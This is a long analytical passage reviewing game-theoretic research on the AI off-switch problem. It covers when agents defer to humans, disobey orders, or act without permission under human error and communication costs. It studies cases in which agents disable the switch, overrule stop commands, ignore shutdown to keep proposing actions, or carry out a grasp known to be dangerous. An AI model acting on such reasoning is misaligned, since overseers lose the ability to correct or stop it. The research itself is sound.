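Wängberg and colleagues present their result as a complete account for any belief and any pattern of human error, in which the agent's choice depends on only five numbers: P(U ≥ 0), r₊, r₋, g and h. This improves on the original paper, which assumed a normal belief and a particular noise curve. But the five numbers are sufficient only if the human's chance of error doesn't vary with the size of the benefit or harm.

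Suppose half of the bad meeting changes each do 0.2 of harm and the other half do 1.8, so the average harm is still 1. She catches all the serious ones and none of the minor ones. She blocks only half of the bad changes but prevents 90% of the harm, which is worth 0.09. Under the five-number formula, she prevents only half of the harm, worth 0.05. If she also wrongly refuses 7% of the good changes, which loses 0.063, the true Δ is 0.027 and the agent should ask her. The formula gives −0.013, so an agent using it would disable the switch. The noisy human in the 2017 paper errs in the same way, so the formula underestimates the value of asking that human too.

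Benavoli and colleagues also find it "counterintuitive" to describe an irrational human as one who minimises her own utility, and they point out that the agent in this version of the model never learns her preferences. The first objection doesn't affect the calculation for a yes-or-no question, because a mistake and a reversed preference lead her to press the same button with the same probability. It matters more when she has several options. A person choosing among five meeting times might pick the second best by mistake, whereas someone with reversed preferences would pick the worst.

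Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop extended this approach to settings with more than one agent in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025). In one setting, a defending agent faces an adversary, as in cybersecurity, and can ask a human which move to make. They proved that a human who chooses at random never gives the defender a strict reason to ask. When they averaged over every pair of symmetric games with two moves per player, they found that the human error the defender tolerated rose almost linearly with its uncertainty about which game it was playing, much as in the equal-stakes case above.

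In a second setting, two agents can both ask for supervision. When the agents are unsure whether their interests conflict, an agent can, under some conditions, become more inclined to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational. The rule that agents defer more to a more rational human may therefore not hold for groups of agents.

### An agent that can refuse an order

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, dropped the rule that the agent must accept the human's answer. Their agent hears the human's order and then decides whether to follow it. One of their examples is a self-driving car, which should give way when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

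In each round of their main model, the human orders one of several actions and the agent carries out that action or a different one. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. The human knows the weights, and the agent has to infer them from her orders. As before, she is noisy, and the worse an action is for her, the less likely she is to order it.

Milli and colleagues proved that an agent that acts on its average estimate of the weights never does worse, in expectation, than one that obeys every order. The reason is the same as for Good's gambler, because the agent can treat the order as evidence and still obey it. They also proved that the best agent obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If she isn't, an agent must sometimes disobey to do better than one that always obeys.

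They then ran simulations with 10 actions, 10 features and a noise level of η = 2. The agent estimated the human's feature weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that made her past orders most probable. It earned more than a blindly obedient agent, and its advantage grew towards the largest possible value. Its obedience fell as it learned, until it followed her orders only when they were optimal. When the human made more errors, the eventual advantage was larger, but it took longer to appear because her orders were weaker evidence of what she wanted.

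An agent that may overrule the human always has a reason to listen to her, but a stop command that the agent may overrule is no longer an off switch. In the meeting example with a 15% error rate, such an agent would ask, hear her refuse, and move the meeting anyway, which is the same outcome as if it had disabled the switch.

Milli and colleagues' guarantees assume that the agent has the right model of the human, so they also tested agents with wrong models. An agent whose model lacked some of the features the human cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. An agent whose model included irrelevant extra features was more obedient, and still did better than one that obeyed blindly. Using the wrong value for the human's noise level, η, didn't change the maximum-likelihood agent's actions, because it rescales all of the estimated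 weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

The maximum-likelihood agent also follows the human's first order whenever some possible set of weights would make that order the best choice. Milli and colleagues used this property to check the agent's model. Their modified agent obeys its first ten orders and checks how many it would have followed if each had been the only order it had seen. If it would not have followed nearly all of them, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this agent did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when none were.

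## What does the agent learn from the human's messages, and does enough uncertainty remain?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the agent already has a belief about the human's preferences and don't specify where it came from. An agent that has dealt with someone for a year should be much surer of her preferences than one that has just met her, and the surer it is, the less incentive it has to defer. Benavoli and colleagues therefore include the learning in the game. The human first tells the agent something about her preferences, and the agent forms its belief from that message before deciding whether to leave her in control of the switch.

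### A game that begins with a message

In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message before the other player acts. For example, a job applicant can signal her ability to an employer through her choice of education. In the off-switch version, the human is the sender. Chance determines her utility function and the random errors she will make. She then sends her message, and the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

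The human's message is a list of her choices between pairs of options. The agent then considers a new option, x, that would replace the status quo, o. It can implement x at once, keep o, or defer. If it defers, the human moves again and either lets the agent implement x or switches it off, which leaves her with o. Ordinary signalling games have no such second move. U is the value of x to her minus the value of o. Implementing x is therefore the same as acting directly, and keeping o is the same as the agent switching itself off.

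Messages are free in the basic model, although Benavoli and colleagues also study costly ones. Both players know the probabilities Nature uses, including how large the human's errors tend to be. The human does not choose what to send at this stage, because her message records the choices she would make.

### Learning a taste for butter

In the risotto example, the recipe is fixed except for the amount of butter, which can be anything from 1 to 9. The human likes each amount to a definite degree, but the agent sees only her comparisons between amounts. From the first eight it learns, for instance, that she prefers 6.5 to 3.5, 3.5 to 8.5, and 7 to 5. If she is rational, she also prefers 6.5 to 8.5, though she never said so. But the agent can't tell from these eight comparisons whether she prefers 6.5 or 7, and none of them includes 6.

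To fill these gaps, the agent uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. Each curve is one way her enjoyment might depend on butter, and before any message the agent considers many different curves possible. A comparison rules out the curves that contradict it or, if the human makes errors, makes them less probable. Because the curves are smooth, what the agent learns about 6.5 also helps it predict her enjoyment at 6 and 7. The result is an average curve with a band of uncertainty around it. After thirty comparisons, the average curve matches her ranking of the amounts of butter.

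The curve's shape still differs from that of her true utility, and more comparisons of this kind wouldn't fix that, because she would make exactly the same choices if every value on the curve were replaced by its cube. The agent can therefore learn from error-free comparisons how she ranks the options, but not how far apart they are in value. Its estimates of those distances come from its starting assumptions. This matters because the value of asking depends heavily on whether a bad outcome is a nuisance or a disaster. A human who makes errors can be more informative here. If she wavers between two recipes, the agent can infer that they are close in value.

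In a Gaussian process, the values of any two options have a joint normal distribution, so the agent's belief about U is also normal. Its mean μ is the difference between the average curve at x and at o, and its standard deviation σ depends on the agent's uncertainty about each value and the correlation between them. The exact belief is slightly skewed, and Benavoli and colleagues use the normal distribution as an approximation.

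How large σ must be depends on the human. If she is rational, any doubt about the sign of U is enough. Suppose instead that her errors in judging U have a standard deviation of 1, and that the agent expects x to be better by 1. Then Δ is positive only if σ is above about 1.07, so if her messages bring σ down to 1, the agent implements x without asking.

If the human is rational and her list already compares x with o, the agent knows the sign of U and gains nothing by asking again. The bell curve cannot represent this case, because it always leaves some probability on both sides of zero.

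### Four cases

In Proposition 4.1 of their paper from a 2025 symposium on imprecise probabilities, Benavoli and colleagues separate cases by whether the human makes errors and whether the agent has any doubt about her utility.

| | The agent is certain | The agent is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **The human is rational** | Deferring ties with the better alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
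| **The human makes errors** | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected utility is at least that of the better alternative |

The top row follows from the earlier results for a rational human, whose choice can help an uncertain agent but makes no difference to an agent that is certain.

In the bottom row, an agent that is certain learns nothing from her choice and loses value whenever she errs. (The proposition omits the case where x and o are exactly equal in value, so her errors do no harm and deferring is as good as not deferring.) An uncertain agent has to weigh her errors against the mistakes she would prevent.

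Benavoli and colleagues conclude that, with an error-prone human, uncertainty is necessary for the agent to leave its off switch enabled. It isn't sufficient, because the agent with σ = 1 is uncertain and still disables the switch.

These four results agree with those of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, but here the agent has learned its belief from the human's choices. An agent that studies thirty comparisons and then keeps only its best guess counts as certain, even if that guess is poor.

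### Doing nothing is not disabling the switch

Benavoli and colleagues count every failure to defer as disabling the switch. They assume in a footnote that the agent works like a recommendation system and proposes an x that improves on o whenever it can.

The premise fails if the agent expects x to be worse than o. If an agent is certain that a new recipe is bad and thinks the human might approve it by mistake, it does nothing. The proposition puts this agent in the same cell of the table as one that forces the new recipe on the human.

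*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines several rules for choosing x, one of which can lead the agent to propose something it expects to be worse than o. This rule, common in machine learning, picks the x for which the better of x and o has the highest expected value. Suppose a safe recipe is almost certainly better than o by 0.5, while the agent expects an experimental one to be worse than o by 0.5, with σ = 2. The experimental recipe might be excellent, and a rational human could reject it if it wasn't. It scores 0.57 and the safe one about 0.5, so the agent proposes the experimental recipe, unless the human is too error-prone to consult.

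Another rule picks the x that the human is most likely to accept. It is called "corporate" in the paper because it leads to many exchanges, which earn money for companies that charge by use. Under this rule, the paper's premise holds whenever some option looks better than the status quo.

The same paper replaces the phrase about disabling the off switch with "avoiding human supervision", which also covers an agent that silently drops a plan.

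### One thousand simulated humans

Benavoli and colleagues also ran a simulation. They drew 1,000 utility functions from a Gaussian process and generated 30 comparisons with errors from each. For every set of comparisons, they computed the agent's belief in four ways, listed here from the cheapest to the most expensive:

- **A single best estimate.** The agent keeps the most probable curve and has no band of doubt around it.
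- **The Laplace approximation.** The agent puts a bell curve around the best estimate. Its width depends on how quickly other curves become less probable as they move away from that estimate.
- **Expectation propagation.** The agent uses a bell curve whose mean and spread approximately match those of the exact belief.
- **Sampling.** The agent draws many curves from the exact, lopsided belief.

The agent never deferred when it used a single best estimate. The other three methods led to fairly similar decisions, and sampling came closest to the best possible decisions.

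The result for the single estimate was inevitable, because the proposition rules out deferring when the human makes errors and the agent has no doubt, as in this simulation. The similarity of the other three is more informative, because it suggests that even a rough measure of doubt can be good enough. But the test was easy, since the simulated tastes came from the same kind of model that the agent used to learn them. Benavoli and colleagues say that the effect of the agent's starting assumptions still needs study.

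### Can a neural network have doubts?

The authors' chart labels the single best estimate "NN", for neural network. They didn't train a network for this test, but they treat one as equivalent to a single best estimate. They warn against building an agent on a neural network or any other model that gives no measure of uncertainty.

The warning does fit a common practice. Developers of language models show people pairs of answers and ask which one is better. These comparisons have the same form as the human's messages in the game. The developers train a neural network, called a reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts people's choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), a standard reward model gives each answer a single score, without a principled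 measure of how uncertain that score is.

A standard reward model uses the scores of two answers to compute the probability that a person will choose the first. This probability describes how variable people's choices are, not the network's uncertainty about what they want. The difference can reverse the agent's decision. Suppose a network gives a 0.9 probability that the human will accept a new meeting time. If the agent treats this as its own uncertainty about whether the change is worth +1 or −1 to a rational human, Δ is 0.1 and it asks her. If it treats the change as certainly worth +1 and attributes the remaining 10% to her mistakes, Δ is −0.1 and it moves the meeting without asking.

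But a neural network can give more than a single estimate. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) adds a Laplace approximation to a reward model after training, applying it only to the final part of the network, which has about 512 parameters. This is one of the methods that allowed the simulated agent to defer. Another is to train several networks and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

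The warning therefore holds for single estimates but not for all neural networks, and Benavoli and colleagues limit it to models that give only point predictions in their later paper. Speed is another reason for designers to use neural networks. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *PABBO* that the usual Gaussian process methods need too much computation at each step for smooth interaction with a person. Their network learns from pairwise choices several orders of magnitude faster.

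It is harder to tell whether a network's uncertainty is the right size. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compared four ways of adding uncertainty to reward models and found no overall winner. In the two model sizes examined most closely, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average. Improvements diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Clark lists overconfidence among the conditions that weaken an agent's reason to defer.

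The variance estimated from a small group of networks can also be far off. With five networks, Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at about 71%. Suppose the agent expects x to be better by 1, the human's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the correct σ² is 2. Δ is then 0.11, so the agent should ask. If it underestimates σ² by 71%, it calculates a Δ of −0.08 and acts directly.

An agent also has to use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the human. Much of the work on uncertain reward models instead tries to stop language models from exploiting errors in the scores, by lowering the score of any answer the reward model is unsure about. Suppose a designer subtracts half the variance. An action with μ = 1 and σ = 2 then scores −1, and the agent drops it. A rational human could have told the agent whether the action was good, and Δ for asking her is about 0.4. The penalty leaves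 the off switch intact, but the human may well miss out on something she wanted.

### Would the human tell the truth?

So far the human has reported her choices faithfully. Benavoli and colleagues then let her send any message and state that the honest one is always best for her. The agent is trying to maximise her utility, so she has no reason to deceive it. A false message makes no difference if the agent defers, because she then decides for herself, but it may lead the agent to the wrong option if it doesn't defer.

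This argument shows that a lie can hurt her, but it doesn't rule out lies that help her. Suppose the agent asks only whether she prefers mornings or afternoons. The proposed meeting change would suit 90% of people who say mornings and 10% of people who say afternoons. If the agent defers, she errs 15% of the time, so it prefers to make the change if she says mornings and drop it if she says afternoons. Suppose she generally likes mornings but has a dentist's appointment on this one. Her answer can't convey that, so she gets −1 if she answers truthfully and 0 if she lies.

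The paper describes a different exception, in which the human makes random errors and may be about to choose o even though x is better for her. According to the paper, if she knows this in advance, her best message is one that makes the agent rate o higher too. She then gets what she would choose at that moment but is worse off by her true utility, so it is debatable whether this lie is in her interest.

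Both kinds of lie require the human to know what is coming, and they teach the agent something false that it may use again. An assistant that wrongly believes she likes afternoons will keep booking them. Benavoli and colleagues expect honesty to be best over repeated interactions but leave the proof to future work.

### Options she cannot rank

The human may also be unable to say which option she prefers, for example because she can't tell them apart. Benavoli and colleagues model this with a threshold. If the values of x and o differ by more than the threshold, she always chooses correctly, and if they differ by less, she names both. In that case, deferring yields a pair of possible payoffs, each reduced by a small penalty for her indecision.

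Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 and the agent is certain of the human's utility. If x is better by 1, she will choose it, so deferring ties with acting directly. If x is better by only 0.2, she can't decide, and deferring yields either 0.1 or −0.1. Acting directly yields 0.2, so the agent doesn't defer. The authors again conclude that an error-prone human needs an uncertain agent, but in this model that is true only for options she can't distinguish. An agent certain of her utility has a reason to bypass her only when little is at stake, whereas with random errors it has a reason to do so on every choice that matters.

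She may instead have several goals that conflict. A new recipe might be better by 2 for taste and worse by 1 for health. People who collect preference data usually insist on an answer, and Benavoli and colleagues show how this affects what the agent learns about her. To answer, she has to weigh taste against health, and the weights may vary a little from day to day. If she gives taste a weight of 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, she accepts the recipe about 95% of the time. She would accept a recipe that was better for both taste and health every day.

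The agent sees someone who contradicts herself and treats her as error-prone, although she has made no mistake. By Proposition 4.1, an agent that is certain of her average weights will then never defer to her. For this reason, the authors consider current alignment methods flawed from the start. They propose letting her say that she can't rank the options, and having the agent learn a separate utility for each goal. They expect this to make the agent defer more often, because several utilities are harder to learn than one, but they don't test this.

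With separate utilities, they prove that deferring to a rational human is never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better for one of her goals without being worse for another. This doesn't require the agent to defer, because acting directly may also be undominated. In the recipe example, acting directly yields 2 for taste and −1 for health. If the agent defers, she keeps her old recipe, which yields 0 for each goal, because the new one isn't better for both. Neither result dominates the other, so the model permits the agent to cook the new recipe without asking her.

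## What changes when communication has a cost?

So far the agent could put a question to the human for nothing. In practice she has to stop what she is doing, read the question and work out an answer, while the agent waits. Let c be the utility lost when the agent defers and she has to reply. She loses c whichever answer she gives, so it comes straight off the value of deferring. In the meeting example, the incentive to defer becomes

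Δ = 0.1 − ε − c.

Each 0.01 added to the cost of asking lowers the human error rate the agent tolerates by one percentage point. The agent tolerates an error rate of up to 10% when answers are free, but only up to 5% when each answer costs 0.05.

Suppose the human never errs, c is 0.05, and the agent is 90% sure that the change suits her. Deferring is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 and acting directly is worth 0.80, so the agent asks. If it is 99% sure, deferring is worth 0.94 and acting directly is worth 0.98, so it moves the meeting without asking. Over 100 changes, asking every time would reduce her utility by 5 units in either case, but it would prevent 10 units of harm if the agent is 90% sure and only 1 if it is 99% sure.

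When an action is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, the agent asks the human only if p and 1 − p are both greater than ε + c, where ε is the probability that the human decides wrongly and c is the communication cost. With a rational human (ε = 0) and c = 0.05, the agent asks when p is between 5% and 95%. It acts without asking when p is higher and switches itself off when p is lower.

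Higher stakes can offset the cost of asking, but not the human's errors. If the meeting is with an important client and every value is ten times larger, Δ is 10 × (0.1 − ε) − c. A human who errs 15% of the time is still not worth asking, but a rational human is now worth asking at a cost of 0.5, which would be too high for an ordinary meeting. Similarly, for the action worth +1 with probability 0.99 and −50 with probability 0.01, Δ is 0.45 at a cost of 0.05, so the agent asks, although it does not ask about the meeting when it is also 99% sure.

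A rule such as "ask when less than 95% confident" therefore can't be right for every decision. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the cost rule to language-model agents. The agent assigns probabilities to what the user might want, simulates the possible answers to each candidate question, and estimates how much the answers would improve its final action. It asks the best question if the expected improvement exceeds a fixed cost per question, and otherwise acts. The tests included guessing an animal, where a correct answer was worth 1, and diagnosing an illness, where it was worth 10. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, including confidence thresholds, in 18 of 20 conditions. Dong and colleagues set the cost per question themselves, so the tests support the rule but don't measure what a question costs a person.

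### Messages already sent and the one still to come

In the signalling version of the game, the human has already sent the agent a list of comparisons before the agent decides whether to defer. Benavoli and colleagues put a price on those messages too. Write g for the price of one message, ℓ for the number she has sent, and ν(x) and ν(o) for what the new option and the status quo are worth to her, so that U = ν(x) − ν(o). The payoffs are then:

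| The agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Defer | value of the option she picks − g(ℓ + 1) |
| Act directly | ν(x) − gℓ |
| Switch itself off | ν(o) − gℓ |

The cost of her earlier comparisons, gℓ, appears in every row because she has already incurred it. Subtracting the same amount from each option doesn't affect the agent's choice, although what the agent learned from those comparisons does. Only the g for the extra exchange remains, so c = g.

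Benavoli and colleagues set this price in proportion to the value of the status quo, as γ|ν(o)|. The agent doesn't know ν(o) exactly, so it uses the average under its belief, which gives c = γE|ν(o)|. (The payoffs printed in the paper leave out the factor |ν(o)|, but the proof includes it.) Let Δ₀ be the incentive to defer when asking is free. Deferring is then optimal when

Δ₀ ≥ γE|ν(o)|.

Corollary 4.1 of their paper applies this inequality to different kinds of agent and human. If the agent is certain of the human's utility, Δ₀ is zero when she is rational and negative when she makes errors. In both cases a positive cost makes deferring strictly worse than the better alternative, so the agent never defers.

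If communication has no cost, an agent that is certain of a rational human's preferences is indifferent between asking her and acting without asking. Any cost, even the second she needs to press a key, makes acting without asking better. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that such an agent will always disable the off switch, although, as before, this holds only if the agent favours the new option.

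An agent unsure of a human's preferences defers to her if her answer is worth more than the cost of asking. Suppose the agent knows that the human's usual risotto is worth 1 to her and expects a new recipe to be worth 2. Then μ, the expected value of U, is 2 − 1 = 1, and the cost of asking is γ. The table gives the largest γ at which the agent still asks. In the last column, the human's errors in judging U have a standard deviation of 1.

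| σ | Largest γ if she never errs | Largest γ if she errs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.396 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.083 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | none |

If a reply costs the human 5% of what her usual recipe is worth, the agents with σ = 2 and σ = 1 still let her decide when she is rational. If she makes errors, only the agent with σ = 2 still lets her decide.

When asking is free and the human is rational, an agent with a bell-curve belief always has some incentive to defer, however small. A communication cost means the agent asks only if it is uncertain enough. With μ = 1 and a cost of 0.01, it stops asking once σ falls below about 0.58. At that point, it still believes there is a 4% chance that the new recipe is worse than the old one.

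Corollary 4.1 takes the length of the human's list as given, because chance fixes her message in this game. If every message had a cost, she would also choose how many to send, which could reverse the result. Suppose each message costs 0.05. If she sends a long list anyway and σ falls to 0.5, her answer is worth 0.004 and the agent acts directly. If the cost deters her and σ stays at 2, her answer is worth 0.396 and the agent asks. Raising the cost of early messages can therefore preserve the uncertainty that leads the agent to ask. The corollary omits this effect and covers only the cost of the final reply, which can only discourage the agent from asking.

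### A cost with no fixed zero

Benavoli and colleagues tie the cost of communication to |ν(o)| because utilities learned from comparisons have no absolute scale, so a cost of 0.05 has no meaning by itself. This solves part of the problem, because if every utility doubles, the cost and the value of the human's answer also double, and the agent's decision stays the same.

But the zero point is just as arbitrary as the unit. Adding 10 to every utility in the risotto example makes the usual recipe worth 11 and the new one 12 on average. The difference between them hasn't changed, and she would make the same choices. The cost, however, is now 11γ, so the largest γ at which the agent with σ = 2 still asks drops from 0.396 to 0.036. If we instead subtract 1 from every utility, the usual recipe is worth 0. The cost of asking is then 0 for any γ, and even an agent that is certain of her utility is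 indifferent again.

Comparisons can't show the agent which of these versions is correct, so the zero comes from its starting assumptions. In the simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, for example, utilities vary around an average of 0. The communication cost would then be almost zero for a human whose usual recipe is close to average, but high for one whose recipe is very good or very bad.

The estimated cost of communication also rises when the agent is unsure what the status quo is worth, even though a reply takes the human no longer. If the agent is certain the usual recipe is worth 1, E|ν(o)| is 1. If its belief about that value is a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, E|ν(o)| is about 1.17.

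The basic condition that her answer must be worth at least c still holds. In their follow-up paper, Benavoli and colleagues describe |ν(o)| as one convenient way of setting the cost. A better measure would be the difference in utility between two options, because it stays the same when a constant is added to every utility. The human's choices could also reveal the cost. If she is indifferent between her usual recipe without a question and a slightly better one after a question, the difference in utility between the two recipes is the cost of asking.

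### Asking permission and tolerating a button

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce their model with an off switch that the human can press and the robot can disable, but their formal game treats disabling the switch and starting without permission as a single move. When communication has a cost, the robot can avoid it by starting without permission and still leave the switch working, because the human can press the switch without a message from the robot.

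Suppose the assistant moves the meeting at once but leaves her a working stop button. With probability w she notices a bad change in time to stop it, and she never stops a good one. If the agent is 90% sure, the expected utility is

0.9 − 0.1 × (1 − w) = 0.8 + 0.1w.

Disabling the button gives the agent 0.8, while leaving it alone gives 0.83 if w is 0.3. With a communication cost of 0.15, asking is worth only 0.75, so the agent won't ask, but it still does better with the button working. In the extended game, this agent has only stopped asking for permission, which counts as disabling the off switch in the original game.

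Corollary 4.1 is therefore more about asking permission than about keeping an off switch. The older results still apply to the switch itself, so an agent that is certain of the human's preferences has no reason to leave it connected.

How much protection the button gives depends on the action. The human can stop a long data-processing job halfway but can't recall a sent email. For the email, w is zero, so the human has control only if the agent asks first, and the full cost of asking applies.

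When the human has a button, the cost comes from monitoring the agent rather than answering its questions. Suppose watching the agent costs the human 0.02 per action and gives her a 30% chance of catching a bad change in time. If the agent is right 90% of the time, watching prevents 0.03 of harm per action on average, which is worth the effort. If it is right 99% of the time, watching prevents only 0.003, so a human who knew this would stop watching and would seldom be there to press the button, even though it still worked.

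If the human kept watching the more reliable agent, she would lose 0.017 per action. An agent that shares her payoff counts that loss too, and it could spare her the effort by disabling the off switch and telling her. The effort of monitoring can therefore give the agent a reason to disable the switch, but only if she watches more than the agent thinks is worthwhile.

### Many small questions and many rounds

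The essay on assistance games lists three fragile assumptions: a rational human, free feedback and a single round. The three are connected. People misjudge long, complicated plans more often than simple steps, so the obvious way to reduce human error is to have the agent ask about one small step at a time. The number of questions then grows with the length of the task. In the essay's example, a household robot asks whether it should shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. It would hardly ever do anything unwanted, but it would need so much attention that it would be practically useless.

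Suppose a plan has the same odds and values as the meeting change, and each question costs 0.01. If the agent asks once about the whole plan and the human misjudges it 12% of the time, Δ is 0.1 − 0.12 − 0.01 = −0.03. If the agent instead asks about twenty steps so simple that she never errs, she answers all twenty questions when the plan is good, so the average cost is at least 0.18, more than the 0.1 of harm the questions prevent. With five checkpoints and an error rate of 3%, the questions cost at most 0.05 and Δ is at least 0.02. An agent choosing among these options would ask five times and act without permission in between.

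According to the essay, such an agent may be close enough to being under human control. It sometimes acts before the human has had a chance to object, but it still values her feedback and would shut down if she told it to. The essay therefore suggests treating acceptance of correction as a matter of degree, and recommends research on how much is enough to prevent a catastrophe. For the agent with five checkpoints, that depends on how much damage it can do between one checkpoint and the next.

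Extra rounds can give the agent a reason to resist being switched off, even if every question is free. In a game of 100 rounds, suppose the agent has two possible actions. It proposes one in the first round, and the human presses the off switch, so the agent learns that this action is worse for her than nothing. In a one-round game it would then have no reason to resist, but here 99 rounds remain, and the other action might be good for her. The agent does better by ignoring the instruction to shut down, skipping the round and proposing the other action in the next one.

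The essay's remedy is a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. A rational human would say "wait" if anything else were worth trying, so when she says "off", the agent can infer that nothing else is, and it has no reason to stay on. This works only if she chooses correctly between "wait" and "off". Each "wait" also leads to another question she has to answer.

Repetition can also make a question worth asking when a single round would not. In the earlier example, the assistant is 99% sure about a meeting change and each question costs 0.05. For one meeting, her answer is worth 0.01, so the agent doesn't ask. If the change applies to ten weekly meetings and the agent would otherwise get no feedback, one answer settles all ten weeks and is worth 0.1. The agent then asks once, for a net gain of 0.05, and has no reason to ask again in the other nine weeks.

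### When oversight has its own price

The models above have a single cost for the whole exchange. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, separate the cost of asking from the cost of overseeing. Their agent has a fixed, pretrained way of choosing actions. At every step it either plays (acts directly) or asks, and at the same moment the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. She can replace or stop the action only if the agent asks and she oversees. Overman and Bayati deliberately exclude overrides when the agent plays, to isolate its reasons for deferring, so this too is a model of asking permission.

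In the version with a shared payoff, both players lose a fixed amount if an unsafe action goes ahead, and smaller amounts whenever the agent asks or the human oversees. Suppose the loss is 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, and that oversight always prevents the harm. The loss from asking and overseeing together is 0.2, so doing both is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 0.4%.

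Two rational players might still fail to choose asking and overseeing. At a 2% chance of harm, playing and trusting loses 1 on average, five times as much as asking and overseeing. But if the human expects the agent to play, she loses 0.1 by overseeing and changes nothing, and the same is true of the agent asking if it expects her to trust. Neither player gains by changing course alone, so they can get stuck without oversight. This can't happen in the original game, because the human hears the question before she responds.

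Overman and Bayati also prove a guarantee for Markov potential games, in which the two players' payoffs can differ. These games run over many steps and have a single function, called the potential, for both players. When one player changes its behaviour and the other does not, the first player's payoff changes by exactly as much as the potential. The human's payoff therefore equals the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's behaviour. The "ask-burden" assumption is that this remainder never falls when the agent switches from asking to playing.

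Theorem 1 follows. If the agent does at least as well by playing as by asking in some situation, switching from asking to playing doesn't lower the potential. By assumption, it doesn't lower the remainder either, so the human is no worse off. A weaker version holds if the players' payoffs may differ by up to δ in any situation. In that case, the human is better off whenever the agent gains more than 2δ by switching.

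This result offers only limited reassurance to someone who cares about her off switch. The ask-burden assumption excludes a human who gets enough separate benefit from being asked, for example because she wants the final say over her own affairs. The theorem also compares actual payoffs, whereas an agent in the off-switch game must rely on its beliefs. If the agent underestimates a danger, it may switch to playing and make both itself and the human worse off.

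Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds private information on the agent's side. In the main example, a warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a top shelf when its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the human can't see from the floor. If she cares about accidents as much as speed, the grasp is worth −840 to her with the damaged bracket and would be worth +430 with a sound one. The robot assigns probability 0.5 to these preferences. Otherwise, she would want the grasp to go ahead despite the damage. Asking has a cost of 100, and overseeing has no cost.

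Tong shows that the best joint plan is for the agent to ask about a hazard when the probability that she would want to stop it is greater than

cost of asking / (harm avoided − cost of overseeing) = 100/840 ≈ 0.12.

The agent's probability is 0.5, so it should ask. The expected harm prevented is 420, far more than the cost of 100.

But the plan works only if she understands that the agent asks only when it has found a hazard. Before hearing anything, she thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she values the grasp at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. If she treats the question as routine, she approves. The agent foresees this, saves the 100 and goes ahead with a grasp it knows to be dangerous. She would have stopped it if she had understood what the question meant, or if her own estimate of the risk had been above about 34%.

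Over several rounds, the agent may gain by asking a costly question that the human will ignore, because the human learns from it to take the next question seriously. This raises the threshold from 0.12 to 0.13 if each round counts for 90% as much as the one before.

### One person, many agents

When a person supervises several agents, answering one agent's question takes her time and makes the others wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. Each agent has a task that lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time that a purchasing manager will accept. The agent can ask the manager, search old records, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The model includes separate costs for notifying her, taking up her time with an answer, searching, and leaving a task unfinished. She isn't always available, and she answers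 at most one question at a time.

Wang and colleagues found that an agent's uncertainty isn't enough to determine when it should ask a question. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the person can answer while it carries on. They also proved that no method that ranks questions by considering each task separately is always optimal, since the best question to answer first depends on which others are waiting. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for when to ask.

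The communication cost c of a question depends on what else needs the human's attention. Suppose two assistants each have a question that is worth 0.1 to the human and takes 0.05 of her effort. Either question is worth asking on its own. But if asking one of the questions now would delay a more urgent task, at a further cost of 0.08, its total cost is 0.13. That is more than the question is worth, so the assistant shouldn't ask it yet. An assistant that considers only its own task would ask anyway.

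The agents in this model can't act on a guess, because a task can't finish until the agent has found the missing information. Unlike the original off-switch game, the model gives the agent a source of information other than the human. An assistant that finds in the calendar that its user is free on Thursday morning doesn't have to ask her whether she is. But it also has less reason to ask before it moves a meeting to that time, so she loses an opportunity to refuse.

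### Should questions be free?

Benavoli and colleagues conclude from their corollary that a human who really values the off switch "should not penalise messaging" to the agent. Their derivation supports only the narrower advice not to penalise the final question and answer, because no other messaging penalty affects whether an agent with a given belief defers.

A designer could follow the advice by making replies easier, for example by shortening questions or collecting several into one message. This lowers the real communication cost, and nobody who values the off switch should object to it. Alternatively, the designer could leave the real cost unchanged and have the agent ignore it.

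An agent that ignores the cost of communication no longer maximises the human's actual utility. Suppose an assistant is correctly 99% sure about each of 1,000 meeting changes. A good change is worth 1 to the user, a bad one is worth −1, and replying to a question lowers her utility by 0.05. If the assistant accounts for the cost of replies, it makes every change without asking, and she gets 980. If it treats questions as free, it asks every time. She avoids the 10 bad changes but loses 50 to replying, so she ends up with 940, and having the final say leaves her 0.04 worse off per change.

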